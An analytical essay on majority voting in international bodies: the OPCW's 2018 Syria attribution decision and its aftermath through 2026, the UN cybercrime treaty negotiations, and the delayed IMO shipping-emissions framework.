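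The abstaining states did not all share Russia's view. Uruguay, one of several states that regretted the end of the joint body, still abstained. A government in that position may have wanted attribution but disliked the procedure, or it may have preferred not to offend either side.

Meier writes that members had never before made such a radical change to the OPCW's procedures by majority vote. They had usually decided by consensus, and members who expected to lose could usually bargain. After June 2018, those members knew that a determined majority might outvote them instead.

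### What the decision authorized

OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the text that members adopted, treats Syria very differently from the rest of the world.

Members ordered the Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The order covers past and future attacks where the Fact-Finding Mission finds that chemical weapons were used or likely used, except those the joint body had already reported on. The unsolved cases that members listed included three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017 and one at Saraqib in February 2018. The Secretariat must report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, preserve its evidence, and share it with UN investigators preparing files for possible criminal trials.

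The order does not define "perpetrators". The team Arias set up to carry out the order later interpreted the word to mean everyone directly or indirectly involved in an attack. The team added that it was not a court and could not establish criminal guilt.

For other countries, members agreed that the Director-General can supply experts to help identify those responsible for a possible chemical attack, but only if the state where it took place is investigating and asks for help. Britain could ask for such help over Salisbury, but other states could not use this provision to investigate a government that gassed its own citizens and did not ask. Members condemned the Salisbury poisoning and noted Britain's identification of the novichok, but did not mention Russia.

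The paragraph between these two provisions has caused much confusion. In it, members affirmed that those behind any chemical attack on a member's territory should be identified, and stressed the "added value" of an independent investigation by the Secretariat "with a view to facilitating universal attribution". Boris Johnson, the British foreign secretary, seems to have read the decision broadly. He said, without mentioning Syria, that it would let the OPCW "point the finger" at the state it thought responsible.

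Arias reads the paragraph narrowly. In November 2025 he told members that it stated a principle and gave the Secretariat no task. He said a general power to identify perpetrators in any member state had been "out of the question" in June 2018, and that members would have to decide on any further investigations case by case. His reading fits the wording, since members used "decides" for Syria and for help on request but only "affirms" and "underscores" in this paragraph. On this reading, Britain got less than the headlines suggested, probably because it needed the votes of states that would not have accepted a permanent investigator with a right to work anywhere.

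The 2018 decision did not create any new punishment. The Executive Council can still refer a grave case to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council, but Russia can veto any sanctions in the Security Council.

### Russia's legal case

After the vote, Georgy Kalamanov, the deputy trade minister who led the Russian delegation, argued in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018) that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to say who had violated the Convention. He said members could grant one only by amending the treaty under Article XV.

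The difference between a decision and an amendment mattered to Russia because a single state can block an amendment. Article VIII lets two-thirds of those voting decide a matter of substance. Article XV requires a special conference at which a majority of all members vote for the amendment and none votes against it. All the states that voted yes must then ratify it. The British proposal would have failed as an amendment, since it received 82 of the 97 yes votes it would have needed and 24 states voted against it. If Kalamanov was right about the law, Russia had a veto at the OPCW too, and the majority took it away.

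The Russian foreign ministry accused Britain of doing so deliberately. Its statement, published by the Russian Embassy in Sri Lanka, said the sponsors knew they could never secure an amendment by legal means and had resorted to "downright fraud". The sponsors surely did know they could never secure an amendment legally, but it does not follow that they needed one.

Kalamanov's second argument was that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against a state, and that attribution is one of the most important elements of that power. Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, had said before the session that attribution could legitimately be restored only by agreement in the Council. Kalamanov also objected that members had relied on the findings of the joint body, which did not report to the OPCW and whose results the Council had made no decision on.

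Iran agreed that the Convention gave the Secretariat no right to assign blame. Ecuador, which did not vote against the decision, thought that anything that might amount to an amendment should have been adopted by consensus.

### The reply from the Conference's general powers

Ahmet Üzümcü, then the Director-General, had answered the first objection in May by saying there was "nothing in the Convention that precludes such a role". The lack of a prohibition is a weak argument by itself, because an international organization has only the powers that its members give it.

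The decision itself relies on better grounds. Article VIII makes the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, the OPCW's principal organ. Paragraph 19 lets it take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention" that a member raises. Paragraph 20 requires it to oversee the Convention's implementation, promote its object and purpose, and review whether members are complying. Using a chemical weapon plainly violates the Convention, and it is hard to review compliance with a ban on use without asking who broke it. Paragraph 37 requires the Secretariat to carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it.

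Members also cited a more specific rule in the Convention's annex on verification, which lets inspectors investigating an alleged attack report information "that might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used". The order on Syria closely follows this wording, telling the Secretariat to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The drafters evidently wanted the order to look like an extension of something inspectors could already do. *Identifying the Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria* (Sossai 2019) examines the legal basis for reading the Convention as allowing the OPCW to make such arrangements, in Syria and elsewhere.

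The American delegation also argued that the OPCW had done this kind of work for the joint body and could presumably still do it.

### A scholar's case against the decision

Alexander Orakhelashvili, an international lawyer at the University of Birmingham, concludes that the decision was *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the OPCW's legal powers. He begins from an International Court of Justice opinion on the World Health Organization, which held that a majority can follow every voting rule and still adopt something the organization has no power to do. The decision's legality therefore can't be determined from the 82 votes.

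His argument is narrower than Russia's. He accepts that the Convention describes the OPCW's tasks broadly and that attribution may not be inherently outside them. He also concedes, contrary to most of Kalamanov's second argument, that creating a body to establish responsibility is not enforcement and so does not by itself infringe on the Security Council's monopoly on enforcement.

He objects to the choice of the Secretariat. He reads the Convention as giving the staff a modest, technical role and leaving judgments about compliance to the political bodies above them. If the staff have doubts about a member, they must take them to the Executive Council, but the decision returns the question of guilt to the staff. He allows that the Conference might have been able to set up its own attribution body, though he doubts the Convention provides the necessary investigative powers.

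He also argues that inspectors normally examine whether states possess chemical weapons, while attribution concerns what a state did in a war. He seems to consider only part of the Convention's text, because he does not discuss the annex's rules for investigating alleged use. He further argues that the OPCW did not think attribution essential during earlier atrocities, such as those in Iraq in the early 1990s, but the OPCW did not exist until 1997.

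His point about cooperation is stronger. The Security Council could order Syria to open its sites and produce witnesses, but the OPCW's members could not impose that duty by a vote. Without access, investigators might have to rely on samples and testimony that others had collected, which would make their conclusions easier to dispute.

Orakhelashvili also asks what would happen if the Secretariat got a case wrong. Rejecting its findings would presumably be a matter of substance and need two-thirds of the votes. With the same 106 states voting, 36 could stop a faulty report from being rejected. A high threshold therefore makes it hard both to grant a power and to correct how the staff later use it.

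He concludes from this that members need not cooperate with the investigators or accept their findings, and that the costs are not valid expenses of the OPCW. Russia and others later contested the funding too.

On balance, the supporters have the stronger argument about Syria. The Convention expressly lets the Conference delegate functions to the Secretariat, and the annex already allowed inspectors to report on where a weapon came from. The best evidence for the other side is that for years the OPCW's members let the Fact-Finding Mission work without assigning blame, and turned to the Security Council when they wanted blame assigned. They may have thought the OPCW lacked that power, or they may only have not wanted to use it. A standing power to investigate every member would have been much harder to defend as an interpretation of the Convention, and according to Arias the members did not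 grant one. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* quotes Russia's representative as still saying in October 2025 that any attribution goes beyond the Convention, and that the 2018 decision concerned only Syria in any case.

### The case for protection and the case for capture

The vote fits the definition of protection unusually well. The joint body had found that Syria was breaking a rule it had accepted, and Russia had used its veto, which 188 UN members do not have, to stop anyone from naming the next offender. Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* pointed out that day that a Security Council veto could no longer block such findings. Matt Cannock of Amnesty International, which welcomed the decision, discusses it in *International Justice Trends in Microcosm at the OPCW* as part of a wider trend in international justice.

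Those who allege capture can show that one coalition won all seven votes by wide margins. Whether that coalition took the OPCW outside its mandate depends on the legal dispute. Syria went further and said that the sponsors had obtained the decision by "threat and intimidation". The sponsors certainly lobbied, but 50 states voted no or abstained, which suggests that members were not too frightened to disagree.

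A more persuasive worry is that the new task would draw the staff into politics. Until then, OPCW inspectors had collected the facts and governments had judged guilt. Meier thought the decision was logical, because no other organization was as well qualified, but warned that changing this division of work would draw the Secretariat into political fights. Angela Kane, a former head of UN disarmament affairs, called the change "totally unprecedented" in VCDNP's *Angela Kane Interviewed about OPCW's New Attribution Right* and said a technical secretariat was entering "a very political sphere". Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, similarly judged that the new investigation team was a step in the right direction but also had drawbacks.

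Commentators also disagreed about whether official findings would make war more or less likely. The United States bombed Syria in April 2017, and again with Britain and France in April 2018, each time in response to a chemical attack for which no international body had yet assigned responsibility. One hope, expressed on Al-Bab, was that the prospect of justice would reduce the temptation to bomb. Meier thought a formal finding of guilt might instead be used to justify strikes and increase the pressure on countries such as Germany to join them.

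The Secretariat had never been entirely safe from powerful members. In 2002 the United States forced out the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani. According to Meier, Washington feared that inspections would weaken its argument for invading Iraq by making the threat from Iraqi chemical weapons look smaller.

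## Russia and the chemical weapons watchdog after the vote, 2018 to 2026

Russia called the June 2018 decision illegitimate but stayed in the OPCW and fought the decision from inside. It lost nearly every vote that followed. By November 2026 it had also lost four consecutive elections to the Executive Council, the 41-state body that supervises the OPCW between conferences.

### The budget vote of November 2018

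The members' annual conference opened in The Hague on 19 November 2018. Russia and China proposed a working group, open to every member, to review the new task of attribution. They said they wanted to settle differences over how to carry out the June decision, not to overturn it. But Sanders-Zakre (2019), in *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*, points out that investigations could not have begun until the group had finished its review. India supported the proposal, arguing that a working group could help rebuild consensus (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, 2018).

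Russia and Iran also tried to cut funding for attribution from the 2019 budget. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Third Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2018) gives the results.

| Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-Chinese working group | 30 | 82 | 31 |
| First Russian-Iranian budget amendment | 29 | 85 | 31 |
| Second amendment | 27 | 86 | 30 |
| Third amendment | 27 | 86 | 30 |
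| Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 |
| Use of the 2016 cash surplus | 97 | 25 | 22 |
| Fund for the investigators' computer systems | 94 | 26 | 23 |

Russia had gained some support since June. Of the 24 states that voted against the British draft then, 18 now voted for the working group, as did 12 others, including Algeria, Cuba and Pakistan. Botswana switched sides and voted with the West. The proposal needed two-thirds of the yes and no votes but received 30, or 27 percent.

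Turnout also rose, from 152 states in June to 160. Because absent states do not count, each side had reason to bring its supporters to The Hague. TASS's *OPCW split* complained that island states that often missed sessions had come this time to vote for an American project.

Attribution would take only about 3 percent of the watchdog's budget. Gulf Times reported that the budget would rise by 3.6 percent to just under €70 million, including €2 million to €2.5 million for a team of ten investigators. The British government put the increase at 2.4 percent in a statement on Parallel Parliament (2018), which would leave attribution's share about the same. Britain, Denmark and Sweden also promised the investigators extra money, so the work might have continued even if Russia had won the budget vote.

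The vote mattered more as a break with custom, since members had never before voted on an OPCW budget. The budget had to go to a vote because Russia and Iran refused to join a consensus, though China complained that its opponents had "forced" the matter. Some of Russia and Iran's partners did not fully side with them. Vietnam supported the working group but voted for the budget, and India abstained on it.

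Russia also reserved the right to hold back part of its dues if the OPCW did not credit it with its share of the surplus. A year later the budget went to a vote again and passed by 106 to 19. Pakistan and South Africa no longer opposed it, but daily reports from the meetings by CBW Events describe repeated calls for consensus and doubts about the legitimacy of the June decision.

### The failed review conference

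Every five years members also review how the Convention is working. The review conference that began on 21 November 2018 tried to agree on a final document by consensus, so a single member could block it, as Russia had been unable to do in the budget vote. Syria opposed any mention of the joint UN-OPCW body's findings. CBW Events reports that a late compromise text was better received than many delegates had expected, but significant disputes remained.

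The conference ended on 30 November without an agreed document, for the first time in the Convention's history. Its chairman, Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, issued a summary under his own name. Britain blamed "a very small minority" that had used chemical weapons or defended those who did, while Russia accused the West of breaking consensus. The next review conference, in May 2023, also ended without an agreed document.

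These failures did less practical damage than losing the budget would have, because the Secretariat did not need a final document to keep working. Members could also still agree. In *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (2018), Sanders-Zakre describes a Canadian, Dutch and American plan to add two families of nerve agents, including novichoks, to the list of chemicals under the strictest controls. A Russian official dismissed the plan as an "ostrich policy" because Moscow wanted many more chemicals on the list. In November 2019, members adopted both the three countries' plan and a reduced Russian plan by consensus.

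### What the investigators found

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds" to believe, is lower than a criminal court's. It cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, and only the members can make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention.

The team had published five reports by the end of November 2026.

| Report | Attack | Weapon | Whom the team held responsible |
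|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

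According to the passages that Al-Bab (2020) quotes, aircraft dropped sarin bombs on the south of Ltamenah on two days, affecting at least 16 people on the first and at least 60 on the second. Between those attacks, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the hospital. The team interviewed witnesses and analysed flight data. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* explains that the team also found a chemical component that tied the sarin to the Syrian government's own production.

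According to The Times of Israel, the team's coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said in an OPCW statement that attacks of this kind could only have followed orders from the higher military command. He seems to have inferred this from how the Syrian forces worked, and the inference is weaker than the evidence about the aircraft.

The Saraqib attack was smaller. The team concluded that at least one chlorine cylinder had fallen on the town, where medical staff treated about a dozen people (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town*).

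Douma was the deadliest of the attacks. The team found that the Syrian military dropped two chlorine cylinders on two apartment buildings and that the gas killed 43 people (Rozei 2023, *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use*). Of the team's reports, this one came closest to implicating Russia, though it did not hold Russia responsible for the attack. The team had credible information that Russian forces shared Dumayr airbase with the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit, and that only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace over Douma at the time (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Western Countries Pledge to 'Hold Accountable' Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria*).

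At Marea, 11 people who touched a black substance from the shells had symptoms of mustard exposure. The team traced the shells to artillery in areas the Islamic State held, according to Arab News.

The fifth investigation concerned a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita. A Syrian helicopter from Hama airbase, operating under the Tiger Forces, dropped a chlorine cylinder near a cave hospital. The gas injured 35 people whom the team identified by name and affected dozens more. The OPCW (2026) reports that investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and obtained results from 13 samples.

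### The dispute over the team's methods

Syria rejected the Saraqib report as "fabricated". According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), Western countries had imposed the team in breach of the Convention, and its first conclusions were "entirely predictable".

The Marea report is a partial answer to the letter, since the team blamed the Islamic State, an enemy of the Syrian government. The letter still had a point, because the 2018 decision assigned investigators to only one country. But few forces in the Syrian war could drop a cylinder from a helicopter, and the Islamic State was not one of them, so evidence of such attacks narrowed the list of suspects.

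Lack of access was a more serious weakness. While Bashar al-Assad ruled, Syria did not cooperate with any of the team's investigations, so the team relied on the Fact-Finding Mission, other governments and witnesses. Orakhelashvili had warned that this would make the conclusions easier to dispute. The team responded by comparing independent sources and sending samples to several laboratories.

The fifth report was a rough test of that method. Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities gave the team full access to the country and to official documents for the first time. With the added evidence, the team reached the same kind of conclusion as before. The new government had reasons to want Assad's forces blamed, but much of the physical evidence predated it, including the cylinder's remains, which the OPCW had held since April 2017.

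Investigators also considered whether someone could have staged the scene at Kafr Zeita. They measured chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder, looked for a marker of chlorine exposure in its paint, and examined how much zinc the brass valve had lost. They concluded that the cylinder had burst on impact and released chlorine.

Critics have concentrated on Douma. Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’* says that toxicologists whom OPCW staff consulted in Germany in June 2018 ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths, and that the Fact-Finding Mission's final report omitted the consultation from its timeline. The attribution team later asked a different, unnamed toxicologist and judged the symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine. Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, calls the team's report part of a cover-up.

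Both articles are openly hostile to the OPCW, and early expert opinions can be wrong. But if the toxicologists did say this, the OPCW should publish their assessment and explain why it reached a different view. Even if the critics were right about Douma, the team's findings on the other five attacks it attributed to Syrian forces would be unaffected.

### Syria loses its vote and regains it

The first report led to another contest between the two sides. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the Secretariat had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In July 2020 Western governments pressed the Executive Council to condemn Syria. France called the team's conclusions "clear-cut" (AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020)).

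The Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. It adopted the decision by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. It gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Ltamenah, the sites where they were made and stored, and any chemical weapons it still held, but Syria did not comply.

On 21 April 2021, nine days after the Saraqib report, the full membership voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the OPCW. The proposal needed only 68 of the 102 yes and no votes. As in 2018, the result still depended on the states that abstained, because 29 no votes from them would have defeated the proposal.

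The Convention allows members to suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a breach, so this power did not depend on the treaty interpretation disputed in 2018. Syria remained a member and kept all its obligations. The suspension evidently did not persuade Assad to give up the rest of his arsenal. In May 2026, after his fall, the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, says some of the recovered bombs match the types Assad's forces used in documented attacks.

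The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, citing the country's cooperation, and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stock. According to a Syrian state news agency report (Eyon 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*), Qatar submitted the decision with 66 co-sponsors, a record for the OPCW, and the Council adopted it by consensus.

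That consensus shows that Syria's punishment could end once its conduct changed. It is weaker evidence about relations between Russia and the West, because Russia no longer had a seat on the Council and could not have objected.

### Russia loses its seat

Council members serve for two years, and the full membership elects about half of them each year. Seats are divided by region, with five for Eastern Europe. The Convention lets the region's states choose the candidates, but says that one of the five should "as a rule" be the country with the region's most significant chemical industry, taking other regional factors into account. Russia had an obvious claim to that place and had always held a seat.

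Russia failed to win re-election for the first time in November 2023, the year after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it lost again in each of the next three years. On 24 November 2026, two Eastern European seats were open for 2027 to 2029. Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to Ukrainian foreign ministry figures published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The Russian state agency Sputnik confirmed the winners but gave no totals.

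Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said a state that systematically violated the Convention could not oversee it. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that more than a third of the Council now belonged to countries with common military and political interests, presumably meaning NATO and its partners. Vesti reported that he also called the voting formula unfair because it made Russia and its supporters vote for their direct opponents.

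The vote totals support what he said about the formula. The three totals add up to 274, which is exactly two votes from each of 137 states. If every state had to choose two of the three candidates, Russia's 46 supporters must each have given their other vote to Poland or Estonia, and the remaining 91 states must have voted for both.

This method let two-thirds of the voters fill both seats. With one vote per state, the same 91 states would have had to split between Poland and Estonia, and one of the two would have received no more than 45 votes. Russia would then have taken the second seat with its 46. The other states might have voted differently under that rule, but Tarabrin's complaint about the formula has some basis.

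Tarabrin's complaint about the bloc has some basis, because a third of the Council, or 14 members, can block any decision on substance. But those 14 members need 14 more votes to adopt one. Tarabrin went on to say that the bloc could now change the Convention to suit itself, which is wrong, because a single no vote from any member state, including Russia, still defeats an amendment.

### Capture or protection

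The majority has mostly kept to what it voted for. All five reports concern Syria, and none reopens a case the joint body had already reported on. In November 2018 Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, warned that a second stage would extend attribution worldwide. The Moscow Times also expected the team's powers to widen. Eight years later, members have not given the Secretariat a general power to investigate them.

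This record makes it hard to prove that Russia's opponents have captured the OPCW. Russia can show that they reliably win votes, but the Convention gives the members power over the budget, the suspension and the Council elections. Its argument therefore still depends on whether the 2018 decision was legal. The elections are its best evidence of domination because they shut out a state that a third of the voters supported, but they do not show that the winners used the OPCW for an improper purpose.

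The evidence that the vote protected people from chemical attacks is also limited. Russia's veto could no longer stop investigators from naming those who had used chemical weapons, which was the majority's main aim. But all seven attacks that the investigators attributed took place before June 2018. The threat of exposure may have discouraged later attacks, but the war also became less intense after 2018, so the timing does not show whether the threat made a difference. Exposure brought Syria's government few direct penalties because Russia could still block sanctions in the Security Council.

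The vote weakened consensus among members, but did less damage than opponents had forecast. Kazakhstan's ambassador said in 2018 that the OPCW would be "left in shambles". Members no longer routinely agreed on the budget and could not produce a joint review of the Convention. Routine inspections continued, though, and no state left.

### Why Russia stayed

When reporters asked about withdrawal in November 2018, Kalamanov said it was "too early" to raise the question. Shulgin said the immediate task was to limit the damage. He accused the United States of building a "mini-Security Council" where Russia had no veto, but said Russia wanted the OPCW to survive.

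Leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention would have done little to help Russia. The investigators would have continued their work on Syria, and Russia would have lost its vote on the budget and its power to block amendments and consensus documents. The United States could leave UNESCO and still pay for the projects it liked, but a state that leaves the convention invites suspicion that it wants chemical weapons, and the remaining members are barred from selling it some controlled chemicals.

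Staying in the OPCW also did Russia fairly little harm. In terms of Daßler and his colleagues' model, the majority took much less from Russia than membership was worth to it. Russia faced embarrassing findings about an ally and lost its place on the Council, but the OPCW imposed no sanctions on it.

Russia also still finds the organization useful. In autumn 2026 it accused Ukraine of breaking the Convention and complained that OPCW experts were slow to visit Russia to investigate. Two weeks before the Council election, Tarabrin said he expected them to come in 2027.

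## The United States in the minority on cybercrime, shipping and AI, 2019 to 2026

Russia responded to its defeats at the OPCW by staying and contesting one vote after another. The United States has been less consistent. Between 2019 and 2026 it negotiated over a cybercrime treaty after voting against starting the talks, threatened governments that supported a charge on shipping emissions, and objected almost alone to a United Nations panel of AI scientists. It also stayed out of an AI organization that China founded in Shanghai.

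### A cybercrime treaty that the West did not want

Before 2019 the main treaty on cybercrime was the Budapest Convention of 2001, drafted by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states. The convention requires its members to outlaw offences such as hacking and to help each other collect electronic evidence. The United States and most European countries belonged to it and encouraged others to join. Russia refused to join, objecting in particular to a clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without going through that country's government. It wanted a new treaty negotiated at the UN.

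On 27 December 2019 the General Assembly adopted resolution 74/247, sponsored by Russia, by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The resolution created a committee, open to every state, to draft a cybercrime treaty. The United States and the members of the European Union voted no. They worried that authoritarian governments would use a new treaty to treat online dissent as crime, and that it would draw countries away from the Budapest Convention. The resolution needed only a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, 40 no votes would have been enough to defeat it.

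The losing states joined the committee instead of boycotting it. In May 2021 the Assembly strengthened their position by ruling that the committee would seek consensus and, if that failed, decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. If the 60 states that had voted no all voted against a text, it would need at least 120 supporters to pass.

Russia submitted a draft that summer. Besides hacking and fraud, it covered offences related to extremism, incitement to "subversive" activities and the justification of Nazism. Governments could have stretched several of these to cover political speech. The final treaty includes none of the speech offences. Most of its 11 offences concern attacks on computers and data, online fraud, the sexual abuse of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

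By August 2024 the main dispute was over human rights. Iran asked the committee to delete a paragraph that forbids reading the treaty as permission to suppress freedoms such as expression and peaceful assembly. Members refused by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. The states that had lost the earlier vote by 79 to 60 were now part of a much larger majority. The committee then approved the text by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024.

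This was a substantial change, though Western governments still got a treaty they had not wanted. It requires states to help each other obtain electronic evidence of any serious crime (one with a maximum sentence of at least four years), whether or not the crime involved a computer. Human rights groups and technology companies objected that some governments punish criticism or same-sex relationships that severely. A state can refuse a request it believes is aimed at someone's political opinions, but the treaty leaves that judgment to that state.

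Russia also kept the chance to add crimes later, because the Assembly told the committee to continue and negotiate a protocol. Gregory Newell had made the same complaint about UNESCO in 1983, warning that a majority could always bring a proposal back. More than 60 states, including Russia, China and Britain, signed the treaty in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States had joined the consensus in the Assembly under President Biden but did not sign in Hanoi.

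### A charge on shipping emissions

Shipping produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates it, gives each member state one vote. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The American delegation had already walked out of the talks.

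The framework would have set two limits on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses, one stricter than the other, and tightened both over time. Ships would pay $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries move to cleaner shipping. Several Pacific island states had wanted a flat charge on all emissions and regarded this design as a compromise.

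After approving the framework in April, the committee still had to adopt it at an extraordinary session in October before it could become law. Adoption required two-thirds of the voting parties to the treaty annex on air pollution from ships. The framework would then have taken effect automatically unless a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, objected. The tonnage condition gives countries with large shipping registries more influence than they have in the vote.

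On 10 October 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the energy and transportation secretaries published a list of measures they were considering against countries that supported the framework. They threatened to bar those countries' ships from American ports or charge them extra fees, to restrict visas for ships' crews, to penalize the countries in government contracts, and to impose sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven" climate policies. The measures would have hurt some countries far more than others. The Philippines, for example, supplies a large share of the world's seafarers, many of whom need American visas.

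### How the opponents won a delay

On 17 October the committee voted to adjourn for a year, with 57 for the delay, 49 against and 21 abstentions, according to Sustainability ME News' *IMO’s Net-Zero Delay Deepens Global Climate Fault Lines in Shipping*. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) attributes the motion to Saudi Arabia, while Offshore Energy reports that Singapore proposed it and Saudi Arabia called for the vote.

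The United States was therefore on the winning side that day, although it had opposed a framework with majority support in April. The opponents needed only a simple majority to adjourn. A state that wanted neither to anger Washington nor to vote against climate policy could support a delay.

Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some of the 57 states that voted to adjourn had voted for the framework in April. The two votes are hard to compare more closely because they were on different questions and open to different groups of states. Only the parties to the air pollution annex, about 108 states, could have voted on adoption, but 127 states voted or abstained on the adjournment. Some governments that helped delay the framework would have had no vote on whether to adopt it.

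The opponents may also have been able to defeat the framework outright. With *Y* yes votes and *N* no votes, a proposal that needs two-thirds passes only if *Y − 2N* is at least zero. In April the figure was 63 − 32, or 31. A supporter that abstains lowers it by one, an abstaining state that votes no lowers it by two, and a supporter that changes to no lowers it by three. Had April's voters taken the final vote, any one of these changes would have been enough to defeat the framework:

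| Change from the April vote | States that must change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters vote no | 11 | 52 to 27 |
| Abstaining states vote no | 16 | 63 to 32 |
| Supporters abstain | 32 | 31 to 16 |

Under a two-thirds rule, a great power therefore has to win over far fewer governments to block a measure than to pass one. The framework would have failed if American threats had persuaded only 11 of its 63 supporters to vote no.

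Supporters of the framework had little doubt that pressure had caused the delay. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, blamed "delay tactics and procedural sabotage" by the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers. Andrew Forrest, the billionaire founder of an Australian mining company, complained of "intimidatory tactics" and offered to help any country or individual that had been "blackmailed or threatened", according to MarineLink's *IMO Adjourns, Industry Responds* (2025).

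The American threats were public and specific, though "sabotage" is too strong a word for an ordinary motion to adjourn. Their effect is harder to establish, because governments that changed course rarely admit they were frightened, and some had other reasons to hesitate. *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a concern that the framework would give the IMO's secretariat wide discretion without requiring members' approval, and that this discretion might grow. Critics of the 2018 decision at the OPCW had a similar worry about its staff. Oil exporters had an obvious interest in delay even without American encouragement.

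The adjournment also delayed stricter limits on sulphur, soot and nitrogen pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic, a side effect that few governments can have wanted. The same session had been due to adopt those limits, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*.

### A weaker text in December 2026

IMO (2025) announced that members would spend the year working towards consensus. At first the framework held up, coming through talks in September 2026 largely intact despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*).

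The next round went worse, and a working group in November ended without an agreed text. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), several delegations now argued that the air pollution annex did not permit any mandatory payment. Like Russia in The Hague, they were disputing the mandate. If they are right, even a unanimous committee would need a different treaty to charge ships for their emissions.

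The committee met again in London on 30 November. The last day of that week was set aside for the adjourned session to reconvene and vote, but on the opening morning the IMO extended the regular meeting to fill that day. The adjourned session did not reconvene, and no vote took place.

Members agreed on 4 December to an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the rules would now enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and that ships would have to comply from 2030. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said the April talks would be about the new text and not return to the old framework.

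Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main concessions. A single emissions limit would replace the original two at first, then split into two at an unspecified later date. The outline also leaves the targets undecided. Companies that missed their target could invest in projects to clean up shipping, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund as the old framework would have required. A group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq had suggested something similar. One delegate said that small island states would probably be the last to benefit, because companies would choose the projects most likely to make money.

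In a statement attached to the draft, Tonga warned that the text was "simply delaying the major fights" until the next session. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said his country was willing to continue elsewhere, for example at the International Court of Justice.

It is unclear whether the supporters gave way because they lacked the votes. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, wrote in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that most countries still backed the core design and that a handful had blocked progress. Carbon Brief counts the EU, China, Brazil and small island states among the framework's supporters. But countries have not voted on the framework since April 2025, and support from most of them could still fall short of the required two-thirds.

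Dominguez gave a different reason, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, enforcement and certification. The Group of 77 had followed similar reasoning in 1982, when it offered concessions on the seabed treaty to avoid a vote it knew it would win. In both cases the majority needed its opponents' cooperation after the vote. Shipping rules work mainly because ports everywhere enforce them, and enforcement would be difficult without American ports.

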